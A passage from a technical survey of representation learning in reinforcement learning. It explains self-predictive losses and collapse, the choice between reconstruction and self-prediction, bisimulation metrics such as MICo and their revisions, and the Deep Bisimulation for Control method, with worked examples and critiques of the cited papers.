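where $g$ is the predictor and no gradient flows through $\bar\phi$. The target encoder $\bar\phi$ can be a copy of the current encoder or a slowly updated average of past ones, with $\bar\phi \leftarrow \tau\bar\phi + (1-\tau)\phi$ after each step. The average is called a target network.

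A constant encoder still has zero loss, so it isn't obvious why this should help. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explained why it does for linear encoders under a fixed policy. Let $x$ be a vector with a 1 in the position of the present state and zeros elsewhere, and let $y$ be the same kind of vector for the next state. The matrix $\Phi$ has one row per state and one column per feature, so the present state's representation is $\Phi^\top x$. A matrix $P$ predicts the next state's representation, with error $e = P^\top\Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top y$.

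1. If $P$ is the best predictor for the current encoder, its error is uncorrelated with the present representation, so $\Phi^\top\mathbb{E}[x e^\top] = 0$.
2. With a stopped gradient and very small steps, the encoder changes at the rate $\dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]P^\top$.
3. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi = 0$, and therefore $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes.

The entries of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ determine the lengths of the feature columns and the angles between them. The columns can rotate, but they cannot shrink to zero or line up with one another. The argument fails without the stop-gradient, because $\dot\Phi$ then has an extra term, and it fails if the predictor lags behind the encoder. In 100 runs on randomly generated problems, Tang and colleagues found that the columns began to line up when they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Even with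 the stop-gradient and a noise-free predictor, steps of realistic size caused partial collapse. Ni and colleagues extended the proof to encoders of recent history, predictors that use the action, and target networks.

Stopping the gradient has a further benefit in a random environment. Ni and colleagues show that the squared loss equals the error in predicting the average next representation plus that representation's variance. If the gradient flows through the target, training can reduce the variance by dropping unpredictable information from the representation, even the position of a fruit that jumps at random before the last move. A stop-gradient prevents this by keeping the variance term from affecting the update.

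But minimizing a squared error trains the agent to predict only the average next code. Suppose one state always leads to the code 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both averages are 0.5, so the two states can share a code without increasing the error, even if the agent can earn a reward from codes 0 and 1 but not from 0.5. A loss that compares whole distributions can separate the two states.

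### What a linear encoder converges to

A random encoder also keeps its columns apart, so avoiding collapse does not guarantee useful features. Tang and colleagues therefore asked which features self-prediction learns. They assumed that the columns of $\Phi$ start at right angles to each other with length 1, that all states are equally common, and that the transition matrix $P^\pi$ is symmetric, meaning that the chance of moving from one state to another is the same in both directions. Under these assumptions, the sum of the squared entries of $\Phi^\top P^\pi\Phi$ never falls during training. This sum is largest when the features span the eigenvectors of $P^\pi$ whose eigenvalues $\lambda$ have the greatest absolute values.

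If a feature is an eigenvector, its expected value at the next step is $\lambda$ times its present value. Self-prediction therefore favours features that persist or reliably reverse sign. The constant feature has an eigenvalue of 1, so it takes up one dimension without carrying any information.

Training may also settle on the wrong features. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an agent switches between two states with probability 0.9, so the transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −0.8. With room for one feature, an encoder that starts near the feature with eigenvalue −0.8 moves towards it and stays there. (Tang and colleagues say it ends at a point that is not an eigenvector. This can't be right, because the objective is zero at such points and about 0.64 at the start, and their own theorem shows that it can't decrease.) Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction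 help?*, proved that if all eigenvalues are positive, sets of eigenvectors other than those with the largest eigenvalues are unstable, so training tends to leave them.

Self-prediction favours features that persist, including irrelevant ones. Without a reward or value loss, it can discard noise that is redrawn at every step but may well keep a distraction that changes slowly. Voelcker and colleagues model a distraction as a separate process that runs alongside the relevant one, so the eigenvalues of the combined process are the products of the separate eigenvalues. Suppose a relevant variable with two values switches with probability 0.25 at each step, while the background switches between two colours with probability 0.05. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 for the relevant variable and 1 and 0.9 for the background, so the combined eigenvalues are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45. An encoder with two features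 would keep those with the largest eigenvalues, which are the constant and the background colour. If the background were instead redrawn at random at every step, its second eigenvalue would be 0, and the encoder would keep the constant and the relevant variable.

When $P^\pi$ is not symmetric, using one encoder for both the predictor's inputs and its targets may create a conflict. Tang and colleagues constructed a problem in which states 1 and 2 both lead to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads to state 1. States 1 and 2 belong together as inputs because they have the same future, while states 2 and 3 belong together as targets because the agent reaches them from the same states with the same probability. Self-prediction with one encoder hardly improved on its starting point. Tang and colleagues then trained two encoders, one to predict the other's next representation and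 the other to predict backwards in time, which improved steadily. They also report more consistent and stable performance from a deep version on DMLab-30, a set of 30 partially observable tasks in a 3D world.

### Predicting with and without the action

The linear analysis fixes the policy and averages over its actions, which can hide differences that matter for control. Suppose that in state A, *left* leads to a reward and *right* to a dead end, while in state B the outcomes are reversed. Under a policy that chooses each action half the time, both states have the same distribution of next representations and the same average reward. An encoder could merge them and still predict perfectly, although they need opposite actions. If the predictors also receive the action, merging the states causes prediction errors.

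Tang and colleagues note that when each action has its own predictor and representation, each representation reflects the transition matrix of a policy that always takes that action. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020) compared versions of an agent that predicted with and without the action as an input, though this agent used an information-theoretic objective rather than plain self-prediction. Including the action improved learning speed or final return on most tasks. The exception was a task that starts with a pole already balanced, where the version without actions learned slightly faster.

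### How the conditions imply one another

An agent could instead predict its next observation. Ni and colleagues call a representation observation-predictive if it determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next observation $o'$, and if the agent can compute the next representation from $z$, $a$ and $o'$. This condition comes first in their ordering for histories:

observation-predictive ⇒ self-predictive ⇒ sufficient for the optimal action values ⇒ sufficient for the optimal policy.

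The first implication holds because $z'$ is a function of $z$, $a$ and $o'$, and the distribution of $o'$ depends only on $z$ and $a$, so the distribution of $z'$ does too. Its converse fails because a self-predictive encoder can drop the background. The converse of the second implication also fails, because an encoder that preserves only the optimal values can merge all 16 positions with four moves left. Such an encoder can't predict its next representation, because with three moves left some positions allow a mistake and others don't.

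Under partial observability, the agent must be able to update its representation from $z$, $a$ and $o'$. Suppose the fruit is behind a cloud and will stay hidden for one more frame. An encoder that discards the fruit's column can still predict that frame, but it can't recover the column in time to predict the following frame, when the fruit reappears. The update requirement rules out such an encoder.

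Ni and colleagues also prove that self-prediction and correct optimal action values already determine the expected reward. Suppose $\mathcal{Q}(\phi(h),a) = Q^*(h,a)$ for all histories and actions. Rearranging the equation for the optimal values gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a] = Q^*(h,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q^*(h',a')\Bigm| h,a\Bigr].$$

Now substitute $\mathcal{Q}$ on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a] = \mathcal{Q}(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a'}\mathcal{Q}(z',a')\Bigm| h,a\Bigr].$$

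The expression inside the expectation depends only on $z'$. By self-prediction, the distribution of $z'$ depends only on $z$ and $a$, so the right-hand side is a function of $z$ and $a$, and this function is the reward predictor. In the paddle game with two moves left and the paddle two columns to the right of the fruit, it gives $0.9 - 0.9\times 1 = 0$ for *left*, which is the correct reward.

The result survives small errors. If the values are off by at most $\alpha$, and the predicted distribution of $z'$ by at most $\delta$ in Wasserstein distance, the reward is off by at most

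$$(1+\gamma)\alpha + \frac{\gamma K_R\,\delta}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, $K_R=K_P=1$ and $\alpha=\delta=0.01$, this is about 0.11. An agent that trains its encoder through both value learning and self-prediction may therefore not need a separate reward loss. Early in training the values are far from correct, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Still, Ni and colleagues point out that DeepMDP performed similarly in its Atari experiments with and without the reward loss.

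### Testing the theory

Ni and colleagues built an agent that adds only the self-prediction loss to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They could compare representations by removing that loss or replacing it with next-observation prediction, without changing how the agent learns its policy.

The first experiments trained each agent 12 times, for 500,000 steps each, on simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, whose observations contain between 17 and 376 numbers. On every robot except the humanoid, self-prediction clearly outperformed the algorithm without an auxiliary loss. It ran 50% faster than ALM(3), a more elaborate agent that also predicts rewards and plans three steps ahead, and matched or beat it on three of the robots. ALM(3) did better on the humanoid, which has the largest observations.

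These experiments also showed collapse outside linear models. The representation had 50 dimensions, all in use at the start. When gradients flowed through the target, the representations of a batch of 512 inputs ended up using far fewer dimensions, especially on robots with large observations, and returns fell. Stopping the gradient reduced the problem, whether the target came from a current copy of the encoder or a slowly updated one. On MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, only the slowly updated target preserved the number of dimensions in use. The theory does not explain this difference, since its guarantee is the same for both targets.

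To test the effect of distractions, Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the robots' observations. Performance fell much faster with next-observation prediction than with self-prediction. The agent with no auxiliary loss did worst, even though it didn't have to predict the noise. This suggests that reward alone was a weak signal for finding the relevant inputs. With 128 noise dimensions, every method did badly on the four-legged "ant" robot.

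The order changed on 20 MiniGrid tasks, where the agent receives 147 numbers per step and earns a reward only when it completes the task. Predicting observations worked best, followed by self-prediction and then no auxiliary loss. Training the encoder together with the value function worked at least as well as training it separately on rewards and predictions, as the theorem would suggest.

### Reconstruction or self-prediction?

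The results depend on what the observations contain and how often rewards arrive.

| Experiment | Observations and rewards | Better auxiliary task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atari, Gelada and colleagues | Full game frames | Next representation |
| MuJoCo with noise, Ni and colleagues | Up to 256 irrelevant dimensions | Next representation |
| MiniGrid, Ni and colleagues | No added noise, rare rewards | Next observation |

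Voelcker and colleagues explain part of this pattern by analyzing linear encoders. A linear encoder trained to reconstruct the next observation learns the top singular vectors of the transition matrix, which best approximate the matrix with a limited number of features. If nothing is known about the reward, these are the best features, so reconstruction is generally better when an encoder has no other training signal.

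That advantage depends on how the states look. Voelcker and colleagues multiplied the state vectors by an invertible matrix, which makes some states look more alike than others. The solutions for self-prediction stayed the same apart from a change of coordinates, but those for reconstruction changed because it measures errors in the observation itself. In the paddle game, a background that covers most of the screen contributes far more to that error than a small fruit does. Voelcker and colleagues find that self-prediction helps more than reconstruction when the encoder also learns from values. Their tests on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, agreed only partly with the theory, with some surprising exceptions.

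Random noise is also an easy distraction to ignore. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested agents against complex but predictable backgrounds and found that they coped worse with these than with unlearnable noise. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment partly by reconstructing images, sometimes reproduced the background in place of its own body. Self-prediction's success against random noise in MuJoCo therefore doesn't show that it can ignore a predictable background, and the eigenvalue calculation gives a reason to doubt that it can.

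Some researchers keep reconstruction but change its target. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) masks out the background of the image the agent must reconstruct, so the encoder still receives detailed feedback but no longer has to encode moving scenery. Making the masks requires knowing in advance which objects matter. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines next-observation prediction with self-prediction over several steps. Its agent passes the representation through a small extra network before applying the self-prediction loss, so the loss constrains the shared representation less directly.

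Self-prediction can also harm learning. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added it to an agent that learns only from experience collected by its current policy. The self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments but harmful in others, and its effect varied more between environments than that of any other component tested. The proposed explanation is that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when the reward provides little guidance.

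## How can behavioural similarity between states be measured?

Self-prediction determines which states an encoder must give different codes, but not how far apart those codes should be. The distances matter because networks tend to give similar outputs for nearby codes. If two states have nearby codes but very different values, the agent will probably misjudge the value of at least one of them.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) introduced a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and otherwise changes smoothly with the rewards and transition probabilities. It combines the difference between the immediate rewards, which is a simple subtraction, with the difference between the distributions of next states, which is harder to compute.

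### Moving probability

Suppose the fruit in the paddle game is about to jump. In one state it lands in column 1 or 3 with equal probability, and in another it lands in column 2 or 4. To measure how far apart these distributions are, we can move probability from the first until it matches the second, scoring each move by the amount moved times the distance it travels.

- Moving the half in column 1 to column 2, and the half in column 3 to column 4, costs ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.
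- Moving the half in column 1 to column 4, and the half in column 3 to column 2, costs ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, which here is 1. In general, a plan $\lambda$ moves an amount $\lambda(u,u')$ from state $u$ to state $u'$, and

$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda\ge 0} \sum_{u,u'} \lambda(u,u')\,d(u,u'), \qquad \sum_{u'}\lambda(u,u') = P(u), \quad \sum_{u}\lambda(u,u') = Q(u').$$

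The two constraints require the plan to use up all of $P$ and to produce exactly $Q$. The subscript $d$ shows that the answer depends on the distances between individual states.

### The bisimulation metric

Two states are close if, for every action, their rewards are close and they lead to states that are close:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Bigl\{ |R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

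In the earlier six-state problem, *forward* gives a reward of 0.001 in state 4 and none in state 3. Both states then lead to state 5, so they differ only in reward and their distance is 0.001. State 1 leads to state 3 or 4 with equal probability, while state 2 always leads to state 3. Matching these two distributions means moving a probability of ½ over a distance of 0.001, so states 1 and 2 are 0.9 × ½ × 0.001 = 0.00045 apart. For both pairs, the distance equals the difference in optimal value.

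This calculation worked backwards from the end of the problem. When states lead back to themselves, there is no end to start from, and $d$ appears on both sides of the equation. We can instead set all distances to zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose two states each have a single action, which leads back to the state it was taken in, and the reward per step is 1 in one state and 0.9 in the other. With a discount of 0.9, the distance between the two states becomes 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1, the solution of $d = 0.1 + 0.9d$. The states have values of 10 and 9, so the distance again equals the difference in value.

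In every finite problem with $\gamma<1$, repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting table of distances. Take two tables that differ by at most $\delta$ in any entry. A transport plan moves a total probability of 1, so the average distance it moves that probability differs by at most $\delta$ between the tables, and so does the smallest average over all plans. The reward differences are the same for both tables. After one update the tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, and further updates shrink the difference towards zero. This argument fails without discounting. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) addresses that case.

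Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. If $d(s,s')=0$, their rewards agree, and some plan turns one next-state distribution into the other by moving probability only between states at distance zero. Both states therefore have the same chance of reaching each group of states at distance zero from one another. Conversely, if the table starts at zero, bisimilar states stay at distance zero in every update, because probability needs to move only within bisimilarity classes, where distances are still zero.

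Ferns and colleagues originally defined the metric with a weight $c_R$ on the reward term and a weight $c_T$ on the transport term, and suggested $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$. With these weights, distances stay between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range, and the two self-looping states are 0.1 apart. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) uses the version without the reward weight, whose distances have the same units as the value function.

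Ferns and colleagues also tried replacing the Wasserstein distance with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, taken over classes of bisimilar states. Total variation doesn't account for how far apart the classes are. In the six-state problem, a reward of 0.001 in state 4 raises the distance between states 1 and 2 from 0 to 0.45 on their scale of 0 to 1, while the Wasserstein version raises it to 0.000045. When they used the total-variation metric to merge states on a grid of 25 cells with a high discount factor, the result changed abruptly from no states merged to all of them merged as the tolerance grew. However, the total-variation metric took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth as long to compute as the Wasserstein metric.

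### Why the metric bounds differences in value

For any two states,

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps, $n$. Let $V_n$ be the best value obtainable in $n$ steps, and $d_n$ the table of distances after $n$ updates from zero. At $n=0$ all values and distances are zero, so the bound holds. Suppose it holds at $n$. For any action, the two states' $(n+1)$-step values differ by at most the reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the difference between their average next values. The optimal transport plan pairs each bit of probability at some $u$ with an equal bit at some $u'$. The values of $u$ and $u'$ differ by at most $d_n(u,u')$, so the average next values differ by at most the average of $d_n(u,u')$ over the plan's pairs, which is the Wasserstein distance. Each action's values in the two states therefore differ by at most $d_{n+1}(s,s')$, and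 so do the best values, $V_{n+1}(s)$ and $V_{n+1}(s')$.

The bound also applies to merging groups of states. Ferns and colleagues show that if every state in each group is within $\varepsilon$ of one chosen member, using the unweighted form of the distance, merging the groups changes a state's optimal value by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.9, this is $20\varepsilon$. Unlike the earlier guarantee for merging states with similar models, this bound does not grow with the number of states. The distance already accounts for how much a difference in transition probabilities matters, so harmless differences do not add up.

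The distance can be much larger than the difference in value, because the maximum is taken over all actions, including those no sensible agent would take. Suppose the episode ends after one action, and one action earns 1 in both states while the other earns 0 in the first state and −1 in the second. The states are equally valuable but lie at distance 1. In the paddle game, mirror images with one move left lie at distance 2, the largest possible for a single catch, because *right* catches the fruit in one and misses it in the other.

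Castro and colleagues point out that the bound can also fail for policies other than the optimal one. Suppose two identical states each have one action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0, and both actions return the agent to the state it was in. The distance between the states is zero, but if a policy always takes the rewarded action in the first state and never takes it in the second, their values are 10 and 0.

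Computing the metric also takes a lot of computation. Each update solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. The 64 relevant states of the paddle game need 6,048 of these, but the full 65,536 states need about 6.4 billion. Castro and colleagues estimate that in practice the computation time grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes it about 32 times longer. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) uses optimisation and sampling to derive variants that need less computation. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2005) extends the definition to continuous states, where a complete table of distances isn't possible.

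### Following one policy

In 2020 Castro proposed a metric that considers only what happens under a given policy $\pi$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$d^\pi(s,s') = |r^\pi_s - r^\pi_{s'}| + \gamma\,W_{d^\pi}\bigl(P^\pi_s,P^\pi_{s'}\bigr),$$

where $r^\pi_s$ is the average reward in state $s$ when the policy chooses the action, and $P^\pi_s$ is the resulting distribution of next states. The maximum over actions has gone, so an action that the policy never takes has no effect. The state that offers 1 or 0 and the state that offers 1 or −1 are at distance zero under the optimal policy. The earlier proof, without its last step, gives $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s')| \le d^\pi(s,s')$.

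Averaging over actions can hide differences that matter for control, as it does in self-prediction without actions. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 in one state and 0 and 1 in another, and both actions lead to the same next state from either state. Under a uniform policy, which chooses each action half the time, the distance between the two states is zero, although their best actions differ. Under the original metric, the distance is 1.

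This could keep a learning agent from ever distinguishing the two states. If it visits them equally often and they share a code, each action earns 0.5 on average. The agent then has no reason to prefer either action and may keep its uniform policy, under which the distance stays at zero. If the policy shifted to choosing the first action 60% of the time in both states, the two states' average rewards would become 0.6 and 0.4, and the distance would rise to 0.2, so the metric would separate them.

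### MICo, a distance that an agent can sample

Castro's on-policy metric still requires the optimal transport plan, which depends on the complete distributions of next states, but an agent usually sees one next state at a time. Estimating the Wasserstein distance from one sample of each distribution gives a biased result. For example, a distribution that puts the fruit in column 1 or 3 with equal probability is at distance zero from itself, but two independent samples from it are two columns apart half the time, so the average estimate is 1.

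Castro and colleagues avoided this problem by no longer looking for the cheapest plan. Their distance, called MICo for "matching under independent couplings", pairs the next states at random:

$$U^\pi(s,s') = |r^\pi_s-r^\pi_{s'}| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P^\pi_s,\;u'\sim P^\pi_{s'}}\bigl[U^\pi(u,u')\bigr],$$

with $u$ and $u'$ drawn independently. In the example of the jumping fruit, random pairing gives an average distance of (1 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, compared with 1 for the cheapest plan. Random pairing is one of the available plans and so can never cost less than the cheapest. MICo is therefore at least as large as the on-policy metric, and it bounds differences in $V^\pi$ too.

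Castro and colleagues observed that this equation has the form of an ordinary value function. Treat each pair of states as one state of a larger problem, and the reward difference as its reward. The MICo distance of a pair is then its expected return in that problem, and an agent can learn it with standard methods for estimating values. After seeing a reward $r$ and next state $u$ from $s$, and a reward $r'$ and next state $u'$ from $s'$, it updates

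$$U(s,s') \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,U(s,s') + \eta\,\bigl(|r-r'| + \gamma\,U(u,u')\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If rewards depend only on the state, the agent keeps revisiting every pair, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the MICo distance. When the transition probabilities are known, computing it directly saves a factor of about the number of states times the number of actions. For the 64 relevant states and three actions of the paddle game, that is a factor of 192, ignoring constants.

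Random pairing has an odd consequence, which is that a state can be some distance from itself. Let state $x$ pay nothing and lead with equal probability to a rich state that pays 1 forever or a poor state that pays 0 forever. At a discount of 0.9, the rich and poor states are 10 apart. If we draw two next states independently from $x$, they differ half the time, so

$$U(x,x) = 0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 10 = 4.5.$$

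A state $y$ that gives no reward and always leads to the rich state is also 4.5 from $x$, so $x$ is as far from itself as it is from $y$. Castro and colleagues interpret the self-distance as a measure of how widely a state's future is spread. It can be zero even when the future is random, as it would be if $x$ led at random to one of two absorbing states that both gave a reward of 1. Their claim that it is zero exactly when the future is deterministic is therefore slightly too strong.

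Two identical codes are at distance zero under any ordinary measure, so an encoder can't reproduce self-distances as distances between codes. What it can reproduce is the "reduced" MICo distance, which subtracts half of each state's self-distance:

$$\Pi U^\pi(s,s') = U^\pi(s,s') - \tfrac12 U^\pi(s,s) - \tfrac12 U^\pi(s',s').$$

Every state is now at distance zero from itself, but the bound on values no longer holds. The self-distance of $y$ is zero, so the reduced distance between $x$ and $y$ is 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, but their values, 4.5 and 9, differ by 4.5. An encoder that matched the reduced distance exactly would therefore place the two states closer together than the difference in their values.

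Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that the reduced MICo distance equals a distance derived from a kernel, a function that assigns each pair of states a similarity that behaves like the inner product of two vectors. The squared distance between vectors $v$ and $w$ is $v\cdot v + w\cdot w - 2\,v\cdot w$, and substituting $-U/2$ for each inner product gives the reduced distance.

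The example fits this account. Let a third state $w$ give no reward and always lead to the poor state. The distance from $w$ to $y$ is 9, but $x$ is only 2.25 from each of them, so going through $x$ gives a total of 4.5, less than the direct distance. This can't happen with an ordinary distance. The square roots of the three distances are 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which places $x$ exactly halfway between $w$ and $y$, as one might expect of a state that leads to the rich and poor states with equal probability.

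The kernel account also provides two guarantees that the reduced distance lacked. First, the difference between two states' values is at most their distance plus an additive term, which is a weaker form of the bound. Second, finite-dimensional vectors can reproduce the distances with little distortion, a property an encoder needs to learn them.

### Comparing states together with actions

Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem of the two states with opposite best actions by measuring distances between state-action pairs as well as between states. The two distances define each other:

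$$G\bigl((s,a),(s',a')\bigr) = |R(s,a)-R(s',a')| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(u,u')\bigr],$$

$$U(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\bigl[G\bigl((s,a),(s',a')\bigr)\bigr],$$

with $u$ and $u'$ drawn independently from the next states of the two pairs. The main change is that the distance now averages the differences between rewards, where the on-policy metric took the difference between average rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that $U$ bounds differences in $V^\pi$ and that $G$ bounds differences in $Q^\pi$.

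They attribute the new metric's ability to tell such states apart to the larger distance between them. But the calculation for the two states, which share a next state where the reward is always zero, suggests a different reason.

| Distance under the uniform policy | Between the two states | From one state to itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy metric | 0 | 0 |
| Revised distance $U$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
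| Revised distance $G$, same action in both | 1 | 0 |

The revised distance between the states is no longer zero, but each state is just as far from itself, so $U$ does not distinguish them. It also fails to do so in the three-state example that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate their change. $G$ separates the states because it compares the same action in both. When rewards depend on the action, MICo's sampled update already converges to $U$, because it averages $|r-r'|$ over sampled actions. Castro and colleagues had suggested switching to state-action distances in that case.

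Zhang and colleagues also replaced the fixed weights with $1-c$ on the reward difference and $c$ on the distance between next states, and adjusted $c$ during training, starting from 0.5. They prove that the distances still converge if $c$ converges. But the value bound by Ferns and colleagues requires the weight on next states to be at least the discount factor, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.99 in their experiments. If $c$ stayed at 0.5, a difference in reward 20 steps ahead would shrink to about a millionth of its size in the distance, but only to 82% in the value function. Two states could then be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in value.

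They revised both MICo and SimSR, a related method that measures the angle between codes. They added the revised distances to DrQ-v2, an agent that trains on randomly altered copies of its camera images, and tested them on nine simulated control tasks. Each result is an average over three runs.

| Distance added to DrQ-v2 | Tasks on which it beat DrQ-v2 alone |
| --- | --- |
| MICo | 2 of 9 |
| SimSR | 2 of 9 |
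| Revised MICo | 8 of 9 |
| Revised SimSR | 9 of 9 |

The largest gain was on a task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a small target. MICo scored 307 on this task, and its revised version scored 963. Some results varied widely between runs, and the scores for DrQ-v2 alone came from an earlier paper. TACO, an agent that uses mutual information to train its representation, scored higher than the revised MICo on six tasks, so describing the results as comparable or superior to TACO's is generous. When Zhang and colleagues removed each change separately on three tasks, performance usually fell, which suggests that both the state-action distance and the adjustable weight contributed to the gains.

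### Matching whole futures

Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, gave the metric a second description, for problems where the agent has no choice of action. Start one random process in state $s$ and another in $s'$, and link them in any way that leaves each with its own transition probabilities. For instance, both might always move to a rich state at the same time. The bisimulation metric is the smallest expected sum of discounted reward differences that any permitted link can achieve:

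$$d(s,s') = \min\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,|R(X_t)-R(Y_t)|\Bigr].$$

A permitted link may not use one process's future to choose the other's present. Suppose a process from $s$ moves at random to one of two corridors, one leading to the rich state and the other to the poor state. A process from $s'$ moves to a single corridor, which leads to the rich or poor state at random. No corridor gives a reward. Both processes produce the same sequences of rewards with the same probabilities, so a link that could use future outcomes would match them perfectly. A permitted link has to choose the first process's corridor before the second process's outcome is settled. Each corridor from $s$ is 4.5 from the single corridor, so the two starting states are 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 apart. The metric therefore also depends on when the outcome becomes predictable.

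This description leads to a faster algorithm. The usual method solves a complete transport problem for every pair of states in every update. Calo and colleagues wrote the whole calculation as one linear programme, with about 16.8 million variables for two processes of 64 states each, and solved it approximately with an algorithm called Sinkhorn value iteration. The algorithm keeps a provisional plan for each pair of states and repeats two steps:

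1. It estimates the long-run cost of each pairing of next states and shifts probability towards the cheaper ones.
2. It rescales the plan to fit the transition probabilities of one process, alternating between the two processes from round to round.

The algorithm's estimate provably approaches the true distance, but the guarantee is very loose. With 64 states in each process, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, it requires about 27 billion rounds to ensure an error of at most 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm calculates the long-run costs exactly. In a small maze of four rooms, the estimates converged at nearly the same rate when a single update replaced the exact calculation. The method still needs known transition probabilities, so an agent that learns from experience cannot use it directly.

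### Distances between different problems

Linked processes don't have to belong to the same problem. Calo and colleagues compared a nine-cell grid with a maze whose four rooms were rotated copies of it, and the distances reflected the symmetry of the maze. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, developed the theory for problems with actions. For a state $s$ in one MDP and $s'$ in another with the same set of actions, they define

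$$d_{12}(s,s') = \max_a\Bigl\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_{d_{12}}\bigl(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),P_2(\cdot\mid s',a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

This distance bounds the difference between the optimal values $V_1^*(s)$ and $V_2^*(s')$. Researchers had used similar definitions before, but Tao and colleagues proved that the distances are symmetric and satisfy a triangle inequality relating three problems. For example, the distance from a simplified robot simulator to the real robot is at most the distance from the simplified simulator to the full simulator plus the distance from the full simulator to the robot.

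They also bound the distance between a state and its counterpart when both problems have the same states. Suppose a simulator has the right rewards, between 0 and 1, and its transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation. With a discount factor of 0.9, each simulated state is at most 0.9 from its real counterpart, on a scale of 0 to 10. If an agent trained in the simulator moves to the real problem, its loss there is at most a weighted sum of its loss in the simulator and the distance between the problems.

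Like the original metric, this one compares states under the same action. Suppose a second paddle game is identical to the first except that the *left* and *right* buttons are swapped. When one move remains and the fruit is one column to the right of the paddle, the distance between the same frame in the two games is 2, even though an agent that has mastered one game only has to swap two actions to master the other.

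## Do behavioural distances help when they are trained into neural networks?

An agent that sees images can't store a table of distances between every pair of frames, and it doesn't know the transition probabilities that define those distances. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) instead proposed training the encoder so that the distance between the codes of two states approximates the states' on-policy bisimulation distance. They called the method Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC).

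### One training step

DBC adds a loss to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. As the agent acts, it stores every observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer. DBC then trains the encoder as follows.

1. The agent draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of it, which gives each observation $i$ a random partner $j$.
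2. The encoder turns both observations into codes, $z_i$ and $z_j$. Their current distance, $\|z_i-z_j\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.
3. A learned transition model takes each code and the action stored with it, and predicts the next code as a Gaussian distribution with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$.
4. The target distance is the difference between the two stored rewards plus $\gamma$ times the distance between the two Gaussians.
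5. The agent adjusts the encoder to bring the current distance closer to the target.

The loss is the squared gap between the two:

$$J(\phi) = \Bigl(\|z_i-z_j\|_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\,W_2\bigl(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\bigr)\Bigr)^2,$$

where the bars mark a stop-gradient. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and takes the square root. Zhang and colleagues chose it because Gaussians need no search for the cheapest transport plan. If the entries of the code vary independently,

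$$W_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|_2^2}.$$

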